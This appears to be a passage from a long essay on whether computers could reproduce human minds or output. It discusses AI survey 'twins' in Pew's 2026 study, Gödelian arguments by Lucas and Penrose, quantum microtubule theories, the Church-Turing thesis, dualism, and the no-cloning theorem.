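The strongest evidence against using twins as a substitute for people comes from Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), which compared the results of three national surveys with the answers of twins that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. For each survey, the researchers made one twin for each of 3,398 to 6,700 respondents (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Over nearly 300 questions, the twins' percentages differed from the human ones by an average of 12 points.

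Some errors concerned current events, which a model's training data may not cover. A quarter of Americans had heard a lot about data centres, but only 3 percent of the twins had. Other errors look more like stereotypes. Among Hispanic adults, 43 percent were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, compared with 97 percent of their twins.

The twins also agreed with one another far too much. Asked who benefits more from trade between the United States and China, 98 percent of them said China, but only 42 percent of people did, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026). Nearly half of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. Although the twins were told that it was realistic not to know things, they answered "not sure" to 4 percent of the opinion questions that allowed it, compared with 16 percent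 for people, according to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026).

Language models have done better at predicting the results of experiments. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. They had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans and used the simulated answers to estimate 469 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. The estimates were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of humans. An earlier working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the estimated and real effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished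 when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have remembered the results. But it consistently overestimated the size of the effects.

These results are compatible with Pew's. An experimental effect is a difference between two groups, so an error that shifts both groups equally cancels out. If a model overestimates support for a policy by 12 points under both wordings of a question, it still predicts the effect of the wording correctly. But a pollster needs the level of support, and that estimate is still 12 points too high. Neither test required the model to get any individual right, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a group's average.

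### Why a good prediction is not a copy

These twins have the same weakness as the language model trained on one person's diary, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an information bottleneck. Many different brains could have produced the same diary or the same interview. In Park's study, the interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For the other half, the model had to rely on what similar people usually say.

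The size of the bottleneck is easy to estimate. In 2019 the linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues found that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits of information a second. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so two hours of talking without a pause carries

39 × 7,200 ≈ 280,000 bits, or about 35 kilobytes.

Park's interviews held less than this, because the average transcript was 6,491 words, which takes about three-quarters of an hour to say.

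For the brain, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that synapses in a rat's hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes. A synapse's size is closely related to its strength, so each one can store about log₂ 26, or 4.7, bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of the usual range for a human brain, the total is

10¹⁴ × 4.7 = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 59 terabytes.

This figure leaves out the wiring, which takes up most of an emulation's 2 petabytes, but it is still 1.7 billion times the size of the interview. Reading that much data aloud at 39 bits a second would take about 380,000 years. At that rate, someone who talked sixteen hours a day for eighty years would convey only about 8 gigabytes.

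A defender of twins can reply that most of this detail doesn't affect behaviour. The 59 terabytes measure how much the synapses could store, and some synapse settings are probably noise. Other settings do jobs that are much the same in everyone, such as keeping balance or recognising edges. A language model has also learned a lot about people in general, so an interview only has to capture how one person differs from the rest.

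Some evidence suggests that a few kilobytes of text about a person contain most of what present models can use to answer survey questions as that person would. When Park's team removed a random 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Peng and colleagues replaced 128,000 characters of each person's answers with a summary a tenth as long, and the models imitating those people did about as well.

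But the tests collect very little information about each person. The 177 survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so one person's answers contain at most 177 × log₂ 3.7, or about 330 bits (42 bytes). That is too little to show whether the rest of the 59 terabytes matters. A surgeon could lose all her surgical skill and still answer nearly all of the questions the same way. The defender's reply is therefore plausible for opinions but untested for skills. It is wrong about particular memories, because nobody could work out the name of the surgeon's first teacher from general knowledge of people.

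### Output without the person

The twins are poor copies of individuals, but some of their faults don't make them less capable. On a Pew question about which of several rights the First Amendment guarantees, 98 percent of the twins answered correctly, compared with 52 percent of people. A twin that knows more law than the person it copies is an inaccurate copy, but it can complete every task that required that person's knowledge of law. Being too rational in experiments doesn't make a twin less capable either, unless the task is to predict what real people will do. Even at that task, GPT-4 roughly equalled human forecasters in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues.

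Language models can also reproduce much of what people produce without reproducing any particular person. They learned from text by an enormous number of people, and they now write programs, translations and summaries that people would otherwise have to write, though they contain no model of any one programmer or translator. This supports the version of the argument that requires a machine only to match humanity's output, even if nobody ever copies a mind. It doesn't establish that version, because humanity also produces things that no language model has yet produced, and survey answers and choices between slot machines are a very small sample of what people do.

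The lack of variety is a more serious fault, because eight billion twins running on one language model would tend to make the same mistakes, like copies of a single emulated person. More information about each person helps. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, simulations given only demographic facts varied 70 percent as much as the participants, and adding the interviews and survey answers raised this to 87 percent. Using several models might also help. In Pew Research Center's comparison, GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them look more moderate.

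## The claim that human thought cannot be computed

Emulations and digital twins are both computer programs. If human thinking includes something no program can do, a better scan or a longer interview won't let them reproduce it, and the first step of the argument fails for ordinary computers. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose believed they could use a theorem of mathematical logic to prove that human thinking does include something no program can do.

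### What no program can work out

Some programs stop and others run forever. For example, a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes stops only if such a number exists. Running it for a year without a result doesn't settle whether it will ever stop.

The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. The logician Martin Davis formulated the problem in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), though people usually credit it to Turing. No program can solve the problem, for the following reason.

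1. Suppose a program H solves it.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite. If H's answer is "stops", D runs for ever, and if H's answer is "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. Whichever answer H produces about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong. H therefore can't exist.

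A more modest program might still get many cases right and never make a mistake. Suppose A is such a program, and all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A takes two numbers, *q* and *n*, and stops only if it has established that program *q* never stops on input *n*. When the two numbers are equal, A's computation depends on a single number, so some program on the list, program *k*, does the same computation. Running A on the pair (*k*, *k*) is then the same as running program *k* on input *k*. If that computation stopped, A would have wrongly established that it never stops. So the computation never stops, and A can't establish this, but anyone who follows the reasoning and trusts A never to be wrong knows that it never stops.

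Penrose used this version, which the logician Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, describes as very close to a general form of Gödel's theorem. Gödel's own version, from 1931, is about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The first incompleteness theorem, as Koellner (2018) puts it, is that every consistent formal system that is strong enough leaves some mathematical truths unproved. "Strong enough" means that it includes basic arithmetic. In outline, the proof goes like this:

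1. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which turns statements about proofs into statements about whole numbers.
2. He built a statement G that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G.
3. If the system proved G, it could also check that proof by arithmetic and so prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent.
4. A consistent system therefore does not prove G. Since this is just what G states, G is true.

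The system can carry out most of this reasoning itself. It can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". But Gödel's second theorem shows that if the system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

### Lucas and Penrose

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas applied the theorem to people. Suppose someone claims that a formal system F captures everything a certain mathematician can establish. She looks at F, constructs its statement G, and sees that G is true. F can't prove G, so she can do something F can't. The same argument applies to any other formal system, and every program that produces theorems corresponds to one, so Lucas concluded that she is not equivalent to any program.

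Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at much greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the second book he draws a slightly weaker conclusion than Lucas did, that mathematicians do not discover truths by following any procedure they could know to be sound (free of false results).

### Knowing that a system is consistent

The mathematician must know that F is consistent to see that G is true. Hilary Putnam pointed this out in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper, in reply to an earlier version of the argument. The mathematician can prove that if F is consistent then G is true, but F can prove that too. A short program can also construct such a sentence for any system.

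Mathematicians can be wrong about whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for deriving arithmetic from logic, and in 1902, with the second volume at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. In a stranger example from Feferman, a mathematician adds to ordinary arithmetic the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting system is consistent, but if she then adds the true statement that this new system is consistent, she gets a contradiction.

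In a later review, *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995), Putnam objected that a program could reproduce a mathematician's reasoning and be sound, yet be too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound. An emulation of a mathematician would be such a program. Suppose F contains everything the emulation would ever accept as proved. To see that F's statement G is true, the mathematician would have to know that a program with petabytes of data about her synapses will never contradict itself. Since the emulation does what she does, she would also have to know that she will never contradict herself. She probably will at some point, and an inconsistent system proves everything, so Gödel's theorem would then put no limit on F. Turing had made much the same point in a 1947 lecture, where he said that a machine that has to be infallible can't also be intelligent.

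Penrose replied that mistakes don't undermine his argument because mathematicians can find and correct them. He was concerned with what they accept as beyond doubt after checking, and with what they could establish in principle. He also thought it implausible that people run on a sound procedure they could never recognise, because a flawless procedure for abstract mathematics would have given our ancestors no selective advantage. He added that engineers who trained a robot to do mathematics would know the training procedure, so they could in principle work out which system the robot embodied.

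The first reply has some force, since mathematics as a whole is much more reliable than any mathematician. But Frege's system had also survived checking until Russell found a contradiction in it. The point about natural selection counts against a flawless procedure, but we would expect evolution to produce a fallible one that people improve by criticising each other. Knowing how the robot was trained is very different from knowing that it is consistent. Engineers know a language model's training procedure and every number in the finished model, but they still can't tell in advance what it will get wrong.

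*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thought more interesting than the first and widely ignored. The mathematician starts by supposing that she is F, instead of inspecting F and finding it consistent. She reasons: "Suppose I am F. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and F is still sound with 'I am F' added as an axiom. The Gödel statement of this larger system is therefore true, but the system can't prove it. Yet I have just worked out that the statement is true if I am F, and the larger system should be able to do the same. So I am not F."

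In Penrose's second argument, her certainty comes from confidence in her own soundness, and Chalmers objected that this confidence leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a computer. Suppose she is certain that all her firm beliefs are true, and considers the sentence "This sentence is not one of my firm beliefs." If she firmly believed it, it would be false, and she is certain that she has no false firm beliefs. So she concludes that she doesn't firmly believe it. But that conclusion is the sentence itself, so she has proved it and now firmly believes it. The sensible response is to give up her certainty that she is sound, which Penrose's second argument requires.

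Penrose answered in 1996 that he needed this certainty only for statements that a given computation never stops, which excludes sentences about belief. But the argument depends on "I am F", which isn't a statement of that kind either. In a companion paper to his 2018 article, Koellner built a formal system that can express the second argument and found that the argument fails there.

Raatikainen lists many logicians and philosophers, beginning with Gödel and Turing, who think such arguments are flawed. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) claims to prove that Lucas's method would make his own arithmetic inconsistent.

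None of this shows that thought *is* computable. Feferman considers computational models of the mind extremely implausible, but says Penrose's argument does nothing to support his view. Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. Nobody has ruled out the second possibility, and it seems no stranger than the first.

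### Quantum collapse in microtubules

Penrose thinks mental states depend on the same physical laws as inanimate objects, so if thought isn't computable, some physical law isn't either. None of the established laws is obviously uncomputable, so he looked in an area where physics is unfinished.

In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, such as being in two places. When someone measures it, they find only one of them. Physicists disagree about whether this "collapse" is a real event. Penrose proposed that it is, and that gravity causes it. If a superposition involves two different arrangements of mass, it collapses by itself after a time of about

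*τ* = *ħ* / *E*,

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *E* is a measure of the gravitational difference between the two arrangements. The more mass is involved and the further it is displaced, the sooner the collapse. Standard theory treats the outcome of a measurement as random. Penrose suggested that in this kind of collapse it is neither random nor computable.

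Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this might happen in the microtubules of brain cells. Microtubules are tubes about 25 nanometres wide that give cells their shape and serve as tracks for transport. They are made of a protein called tubulin, and Hameroff and Penrose supposed that each tubulin could be in a superposition of two shapes. In the 1990s they calculated that about 20 billion tubulins in superposition together would collapse after 25 milliseconds, which fits a rhythm of 40 cycles a second in the brain's electrical activity. They took each collapse to be a moment of conscious experience.

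Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected in 1995 that the gout drug colchicine breaks up microtubules without making patients unconscious. Penrose and Hameroff called Grush and Churchland's arguments highly misleading and partly wrong, and Hameroff answered that little of the drug gets into the brain.

A more serious problem is that surrounding molecules disturb a superposition, and this happens faster in a warm, wet place like a brain cell. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron that is both firing and not firing, and about 10⁻¹³ seconds for a microtubule. The microtubule's superposition would have to last about 250 billion times longer to collapse after 25 milliseconds.

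Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in the same journal in 2002. They noticed that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. They also said that Tegmark had modelled a pulse of charge travelling along the tube, while their theory was about proteins that shift by much less. Correcting for this difference gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least 250 times too short. To reach tens of milliseconds, they also assumed that ordered water and a gel of other proteins shield the microtubule. So Tegmark's 10⁻¹³ seconds may well be wrong for their model, but the figure they need depends on shielding that they did not measure.

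### What the experiments measured

Later experiments have found some unexpected properties in microtubules. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues excited the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules with ultraviolet light and found that the energy spread about 6.6 nanometres, further than the usual theory explains. Two anaesthetics shortened the distance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that tubulin re-emits a larger share of the ultraviolet light it absorbs when it is assembled into microtubules than when it is loose. This fits a quantum effect called superradiance, in which many molecules emit light together. Both experiments used purified protein outside any brain, and the excited states lasted nanoseconds.

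Also in 2024, Michael Wiest's group gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, before anaesthetising them with isoflurane. The rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex of turning over when laid on their backs. This suggests that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules. But the group measured no quantum state, and since microtubules carry supplies around the cell, stabilising them could affect anaesthesia in ordinary chemical ways.

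Sandro Donadi and colleagues tested the gravitational part in 2021. In the simplest version of gravity-related collapse, which the physicist Lajos Diósi worked out, collapsing particles should give off faint radiation. The team looked for it with a germanium detector under an Italian mountain and found less than the theory predicts, which rules that version out. Penrose's own version doesn't specify how collapse happens and need not produce radiation, so the experiment doesn't rule it out, but this also makes it harder to test.

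If a microtubule stayed in superposition for the full 25 milliseconds, that would suggest the brain is a kind of quantum computer. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, however slowly, so the result would not confirm that human thought cannot be computed. For Penrose to be right, the outcomes of collapse must follow an uncomputable rule, and neither he nor Hameroff has stated one that an experimenter could check.

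### Two theses with similar names

People who think that brains can be simulated sometimes appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing put forward independently in the 1930s. At the time, a "computer" was a person whose job was to calculate by rote, with pencil and paper, following a finite list of exact instructions and using no insight. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that such a person can.

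The philosopher John Searle inferred from the Church-Turing thesis that a computer can obviously simulate the operations of the brain. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, uses the thesis to equate human-level intelligence with a universal Turing machine. Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis, argues that it supports neither claim. The fact that a machine can do whatever a clerk does by following rules implies nothing about what the clerk's brain does when she isn't following any, or about the cells that let her follow them. The fact that the brain is physical doesn't support the claims either, because two things can be physical without either being able to do what the other does, as Heck and Rapaport (2013) both point out.

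Applying results about Turing machines to brains requires the physical Church-Turing thesis, a claim about physics that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system can compute. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch gave an early version, that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He noticed that a Turing machine cannot do this if classical physics is true, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine works in discrete steps. He therefore described a universal quantum computer and claimed without proof that it could perform such simulations.

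*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) sets out the case for the thesis in three steps. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics underlies everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer.

Speed matters because capability includes a time limit. Describing the state of 300 quantum bits can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If thinking relied on large quantum computations, it would be computable, but ordinary computers would never finish them, so engineers would need quantum computers.

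The thesis is a claim about nature and could be false. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses it to connect computer science with physics, but Copeland calls a closely related version, in which the machine simulates a system to any desired accuracy, an open question. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation can start from computable conditions and develop in an uncomputable way, though nobody knows whether those starting conditions occur in nature. More recently, Toby Cubitt and colleagues built the halting problem into a question about the energy levels of a quantum material, though their model was rather artificial. The logician Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that any machine with discrete parts, a minimum part size and a maximum signal speed is computable, but his assumptions exclude continuous systems,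 and a brain may be one.

So there is good evidence that human thought can be simulated, but no proof. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms at body temperature very well, and none of these uncomputable examples resembles a brain. The computer scientist Aaronson points out in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* that physics isn't uncomputable just because the first method someone tried for simulating it failed. Nor do the poor simulations of the worm show that it is uncomputable, since they have much more ordinary explanations.

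### Muraleedharan's three arguments

In *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, Muraleedharan (2022) tries to refute both the Church-Turing thesis and the claim that human minds can be simulated. He begins with the question "Is your memory infinite?" A Turing machine has an endless tape by definition. If it checks the tape square by square, it never finishes. If it answers "yes" without checking, the same program would wrongly answer "yes" on a machine with a long but finite tape. Muraleedharan concludes that no Turing machine can answer the question, but that the mathematician who defined the machine can.

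But the mathematician hasn't checked the tape either. She knows it is endless because she stipulated that it is, and if someone secretly swapped in a finite one, she would be wrong in the same way as the program. A machine given her definition as an input can draw the same conclusion.

He supports this with a procedure for solving the halting problem in which a person guesses how much memory a program needs. He argues that a number picked at random from all the whole numbers is larger than any given number with probability 1, so the guess is always big enough. But it is impossible to pick from all the whole numbers with equal probability, and people asked for a large number tend to say something like a million.

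His second argument is about a robot with human physical abilities and a Turing machine for a brain. There are uncountably many possible environments, too many for even an endless list to include. Each calls for its own endless sequence of actions, but Turing machines can generate only countably many sequences. So the robot must fail in some environments where, he assumes, a person would succeed.

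This argument treats the robot as if it had to work out its actions without observing its environment. Turing machines can produce only countably many sequences when they receive no input, but a robot with a camera receives a different stream of input in each environment. Even the trivial program "repeat what you see" produces a different output for every input, so it has uncountably many possible outputs. Muraleedharan also gets uncountably many environments only by including ones with infinitely many objects, which no human has ever tidied.

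The third argument describes an "Abhi machine", which repeatedly measures a quantum system and records the results. Because the results are random, they could form any endless sequence of 0s and 1s, including sequences that no Turing machine can compute. According to this argument, the brain may get its special powers from this kind of randomness.

An endless random sequence is almost certainly uncomputable, but nobody can choose which one they get. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that giving a computer fair coin tosses doesn't let it compute any particular function that it couldn't compute without them. If people need quantum randomness to think, a simulation can get it from a chip that costs a few dollars. Its random choices would differ from the original person's, just as hers would differ if she relived the day.

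### If some thinking were uncomputable

If Penrose is right and no ordinary computer can match everything that people do, engineers would need the device that Chalmers suggested, which uses the same physics as the brain. Brains are made of common materials, so nothing obvious would stop engineers from building it, but they would first have to discover the physics and then manufacture the device in enormous numbers. The estimates of chips and electricity for eight billion people would not apply.

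It is less clear which tasks ordinary computers would fail at. Everything that all mathematicians will write in the next thousand years is a finite list of statements, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. Penrose answered this objection by saying that someone has to know which statements to put on the list. That is a good answer, but it moves the dispute from what programs can compute to how they could find the right answers in the time available, which Gödel's theorem does not cover. Feferman notes that most everyday mathematics fits into fairly weak formal systems, and that the mathematics used in science apparently needs nothing stronger than basic arithmetic. A machine confined to those systems could, in principle, still prove nearly everything that engineers and physicists use.

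In 2026 AI systems produce original, research-level proofs, some in a form that another program can check line by line. This is strong evidence against the idea that mathematical discovery requires an insight that computers can't imitate. Feferman held a version of this idea in 1995, when he wrote that understanding was the one aspect of mathematical thought that machines can't share. Someone could still argue that AI systems don't really understand their proofs, but that would no longer be a claim about capability.

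However, the proofs don't refute the argument from Gödel. Any proof that a program can check is a proof in some formal system, and Lucas and Penrose never denied that computers could find those. They claimed that people can recognise truths that the computer's own formal system can't prove. People don't have an impressive record of finding such truths either, since mathematicians rarely adopt new axioms and often disagree about the candidates. To support Penrose with evidence rather than logic, someone would have to find truths of this kind that mathematicians reliably recognise and AI systems keep getting wrong, along with a way to check that the mathematicians are right.

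## The claim that part of the mind cannot be measured

To simulate a particular person, engineers need both a program and data about that person. Even if all human thinking is computable, the simulation could fall short because no instrument, however advanced, could measure some important part of the mind. Some people expect this because they think the mind has a non-physical part. Others think the mind is wholly physical but that quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring all of it.

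### Elisabeth's question

René Descartes argued in his *Meditations* (1641) that the mind is a thinking thing that takes up no space. In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask him how such a mind could make a body move. She reasoned that one thing moves another by pushing it, and that the resulting movement depends on the push and on the surface of the thing that pushes. Pushing requires contact and a surface takes up space, so the mind Descartes described could not push anything or have a surface.

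Descartes answered that people already believe in something similar, because they think of a stone's weight as a quality that moves the stone without any surface pressing on it. Elisabeth replied that she would find it easier to believe that the mind was material than that an immaterial thing could move a body.

Physicists no longer think that one thing has to touch another to move it, so her objection is weaker now than it was in 1643. But physicists can calculate how strongly a magnet pulls at any distance, and no dualist has produced a similar law for minds.

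People often claim that the mind has a non-physical part without describing what that part does. In *Think You Can Simulate A Brain?*, Briggs (2016) estimates that simulating a brain would take at least 10³¹ transistors and accepts that engineers might have them in about a century. He then says, without argument, that the simulation still wouldn't work because people are "not solely material". One reader replied that a functional equivalent would be good enough, but that depends on what the non-physical part does.

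### Three things a non-physical part might do

Suppose an emulation reproduces everything physical about a woman's brain and leaves out her non-physical part. There are three possibilities:

1. The non-physical part has no effect on her behaviour. The emulation then behaves as she does and can complete the same tasks.
2. It has regular effects. For example, whenever she decides to raise her arm, certain neurons fire slightly more than their chemistry alone would make them. The emulation goes wrong at those neurons, but researchers can compare it with living brains, find the discrepancy and add a rule that corrects it.
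3. Its effects follow no rule that a computer could use. The emulation then behaves differently from her, and nobody can correct it.

The biologist Thomas Huxley argued in 1874 that consciousness has no effect on the body, comparing it to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine. On this view, whether an emulation would feel anything is a separate question from what it could do.

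Even if the non-physical part of a mind has regular effects, knowing the rule they follow may not be enough to copy a particular woman. That part might store her memories where no scanner could read them, so engineers would have to infer them from what she says and does. But they could still build a substitute that works the way such parts generally do and train it as a surgeon or a translator, so that it had her abilities even though it was not a copy of her.

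Effects that follow no rule might be random, and a random-number generator could then replace them. The non-physical part would make a person more capable than any simulation only if it guided her towards good answers in a way that no program could match. Penrose makes a similar claim about the brain, but he attributes this ability to an undiscovered law of physics rather than a soul.

In a discussion on the blog Conscious Entities, Mark O'Brien wrote that ruling out simulated people completely would seem to require either supernaturalism or something uncomputable about physics. Supernaturalism alone wouldn't rule out simulating what people can do, because a supernatural influence could be regular or random.

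Fox quotes a related argument from Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett that if scientists found a new kind of event that made physical things happen, they would probably decide it was a new kind of physical event. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, for instance, physicists eventually changed the theory rather than call the discrepancy unphysical. This is a good point about how people use the word "physical", but calling an influence physical wouldn't make it computable.

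### Do physical causes explain everything the body does?

Many philosophers believe that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of an arm is a physical event, so if closure is true, an emulation that reproduces all the physical causes will reproduce the movement, whatever else the mind contains.

The philosopher David Papineau has argued that scientists accepted closure fairly late. Newton's physics allowed for extra forces, and many scientists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries believed in special forces of life or mind. They gave these up as physicists explained more forces in terms of a few basic ones, and as physiologists looked inside cells and found no others.

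Some of the evidence is less sensitive than it sounds. Around 1900, the American chemist Wilbur Atwater and his colleagues shut volunteers in a sealed chamber for days and found that the energy in their food matched the heat and work they produced to well within one percent. A resting person produces about 100 watts, so even a measurement accurate to 0.1 percent would miss anything smaller than a tenth of a watt. Opening an ion channel in a neuron takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A mind that opened a billion channels every second would add only 10⁻¹⁰ watts, a billion times too little for the chamber to detect.

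Experiments on single cells are much better evidence. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict a squid's nerve impulse from the flow of sodium and potassium. Since the 1970s physiologists have also recorded individual ion channels opening and closing, and they have found no need for a mental force. A dualist can correctly answer that a piece of squid nerve makes no decisions, and that nobody has checked every neuron of a person who is making one. Closure therefore remains a generalisation from studied cells to unstudied ones, but it is a strong one, because the same kinds of molecule produce the signals in both.

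### Energy and Eccles's synapses

Critics of dualism, including Dennett, also object that a non-physical mind would add energy to the brain whenever it moved something, breaking the law of conservation of energy. The usual reply is that the law applies to closed systems, and a brain that a mind acts on isn't closed. The philosopher of physics Brian Pitts makes this reply more precise with a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918, which connects conservation of energy to laws that stay the same over time. If a mind intervened at particular moments, the laws governing the brain would not stay the same, and the theorem would give no reason to expect the brain's energy to be conserved.

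I think Pitts's reply succeeds.

The energy objection assumes that minds don't intervene, which is what the critic wants to prove, so it adds little to the evidence for closure.

John Eccles, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1963 for his work on nerve cells, tried to avoid the energy problem. An impulse that reaches a synapse often fails to make it release transmitter. In 1992, Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed that a quantum event determines whether transmitter is released, and that a person's intention raises the probability of release at many synapses at once. Under this proposal, the mind would change the probabilities without supplying any energy.

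But a change in the odds would be detectable. Suppose a synapse normally releases transmitter 25 percent of the time, and an intention raises this to 30 percent. Over *n* impulses, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.25 × 0.75/*n*), so the difference would reach five standard errors after about 1,900 impulses. The measurement would be hard to make in a person, but it wouldn't require much data. No experiment had shown such a shift when Eccles died in 1997.

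If an experiment did show such an effect, programmers could raise the release probability whenever the simulated person intended to act. They would also have to simulate how the intention arises, which Eccles thought happened in the non-physical mind. His theory gives no reason to think this process would be uncomputable.

### Ross's argument from exact thought

The philosopher James Ross thought that logic and arithmetic show the mind to be partly non-physical, and his argument doesn't depend on finding any odd behaviour in neurons. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) he reasons as follows:

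1. Some thinking is exact. When a person adds two numbers, she is definitely adding, and not doing something that merely resembles addition.
2. No physical process is exact in this sense.
3. So some thinking is not a physical process.

For the second step, Ross used an example from Saul Kripke, who invented an operation called "quaddition". It gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below some limit, and 5 otherwise. If the limit is higher than any number a given calculator will ever handle, everything the calculator does fits quaddition as well as it fits addition. Ross argued that looking inside the calculator doesn't settle which operation it performs, because real parts wear out and jam. A device that goes wrong with large numbers could be a faulty adding machine or a perfect machine for something else. He concluded that calculators only simulate addition.

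People have the same problem, since everything a person has ever calculated also fits quaddition with a high enough limit. Kripke originally used the example to raise doubts about people. Ross answered that anyone who denies that people really add or reason validly has no grounds for trusting his own arguments. But reasoning can be reliable without being exact in Ross's sense, just as shopkeepers trust a calculator's totals without settling whether it adds or quadds.

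Peter Dillard objected in 2011 that the example shows only that observers can't tell which operation a machine performs, and that the machine may still perform a definite one. Edward Feser defended Ross in 2013, arguing that even all the physical facts together would not determine which operation it performs.

Capability doesn't depend on who is right. Ross's calculator and a person who adds perfectly give the same answer to every sum anyone will set them. If exactness makes no difference to the answers, a simulation doesn't need it.

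### Could a machine have a soul?

The argument so far assumes that a machine would lack whatever non-physical part people have. Brian Cutter, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, questions this assumption in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that some future AI systems will have immaterial souls. Cutter argues that people who believe humans have such souls should give the hypothesis at least a middling probability, provided that engineers build AI with general intelligence like ours.

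In one argument, he compares AI with aliens. If intelligent aliens arrived, a dualist would presumably accept that they had souls, even if their bodies were nothing like ours, and it is hard to say why an equally intelligent machine should be different. His other argument is that a soul may come to exist wherever a physical system has the right structure to work with one. Turing made a similar suggestion in 1950 in reply to a theological objection. He said people who build thinking machines would be no more guilty of usurping God's power to create souls than people who have children.

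If Cutter is right, a machine could also have a soul with uncomputable powers, so such souls might not keep machines from matching humanity. But it's hard to see what a soul could do in an ordinary computer. Designers build chips to give the same result every time and to correct stray errors, so a soul that changed a calculation would look like a hardware fault. A soul could do more in a device that relied on random physical events, as Eccles thought synapses do.

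Philosophers disagree about whether the mind is physical. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran, 51.9 percent of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, and 32.1 percent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism. A non-physicalist like Chalmers can accept that a machine could reproduce everything people do, so the philosophers in the second group do not necessarily think a simulation would be less capable than a person.

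### What the no-cloning theorem forbids

People who think the mind is wholly physical can still doubt that anyone could copy it, because quantum mechanics forbids some kinds of copying. In 1982, William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved the no-cloning theorem, which states that no machine can copy every unknown quantum state.

The proof is short. Suppose a machine takes an original and a blank, and turns them into two copies. Given a particle in state A, it produces AA, and given one in state B, it produces BB. Now give it a particle in an equal superposition of the two, (A + B)/√2. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine must treat each part of the superposition as it would treat that part alone. It therefore produces

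(AA + BB)/√2.

Two real copies of the superposition would be

(A + B)/√2 × (A + B)/√2 = (AA + AB + BA + BB)/2.

These are different states, so the machine has failed. Measuring the particle first doesn't help, because the measurement gives only A or B and destroys the superposition.

The theorem still allows a lot of copying. Someone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare it again any number of times. A machine can also copy A and B perfectly if it never has to copy superpositions of them, which is why computers can copy files. The size of a synapse seems to be this kind of information. A synapse contains a huge number of molecules, and its shape constantly affects the fluid around it, so it has a definite size that a microscope can measure. No-cloning would prevent the copying of a mind only if something in the mind depended on unknown quantum states.

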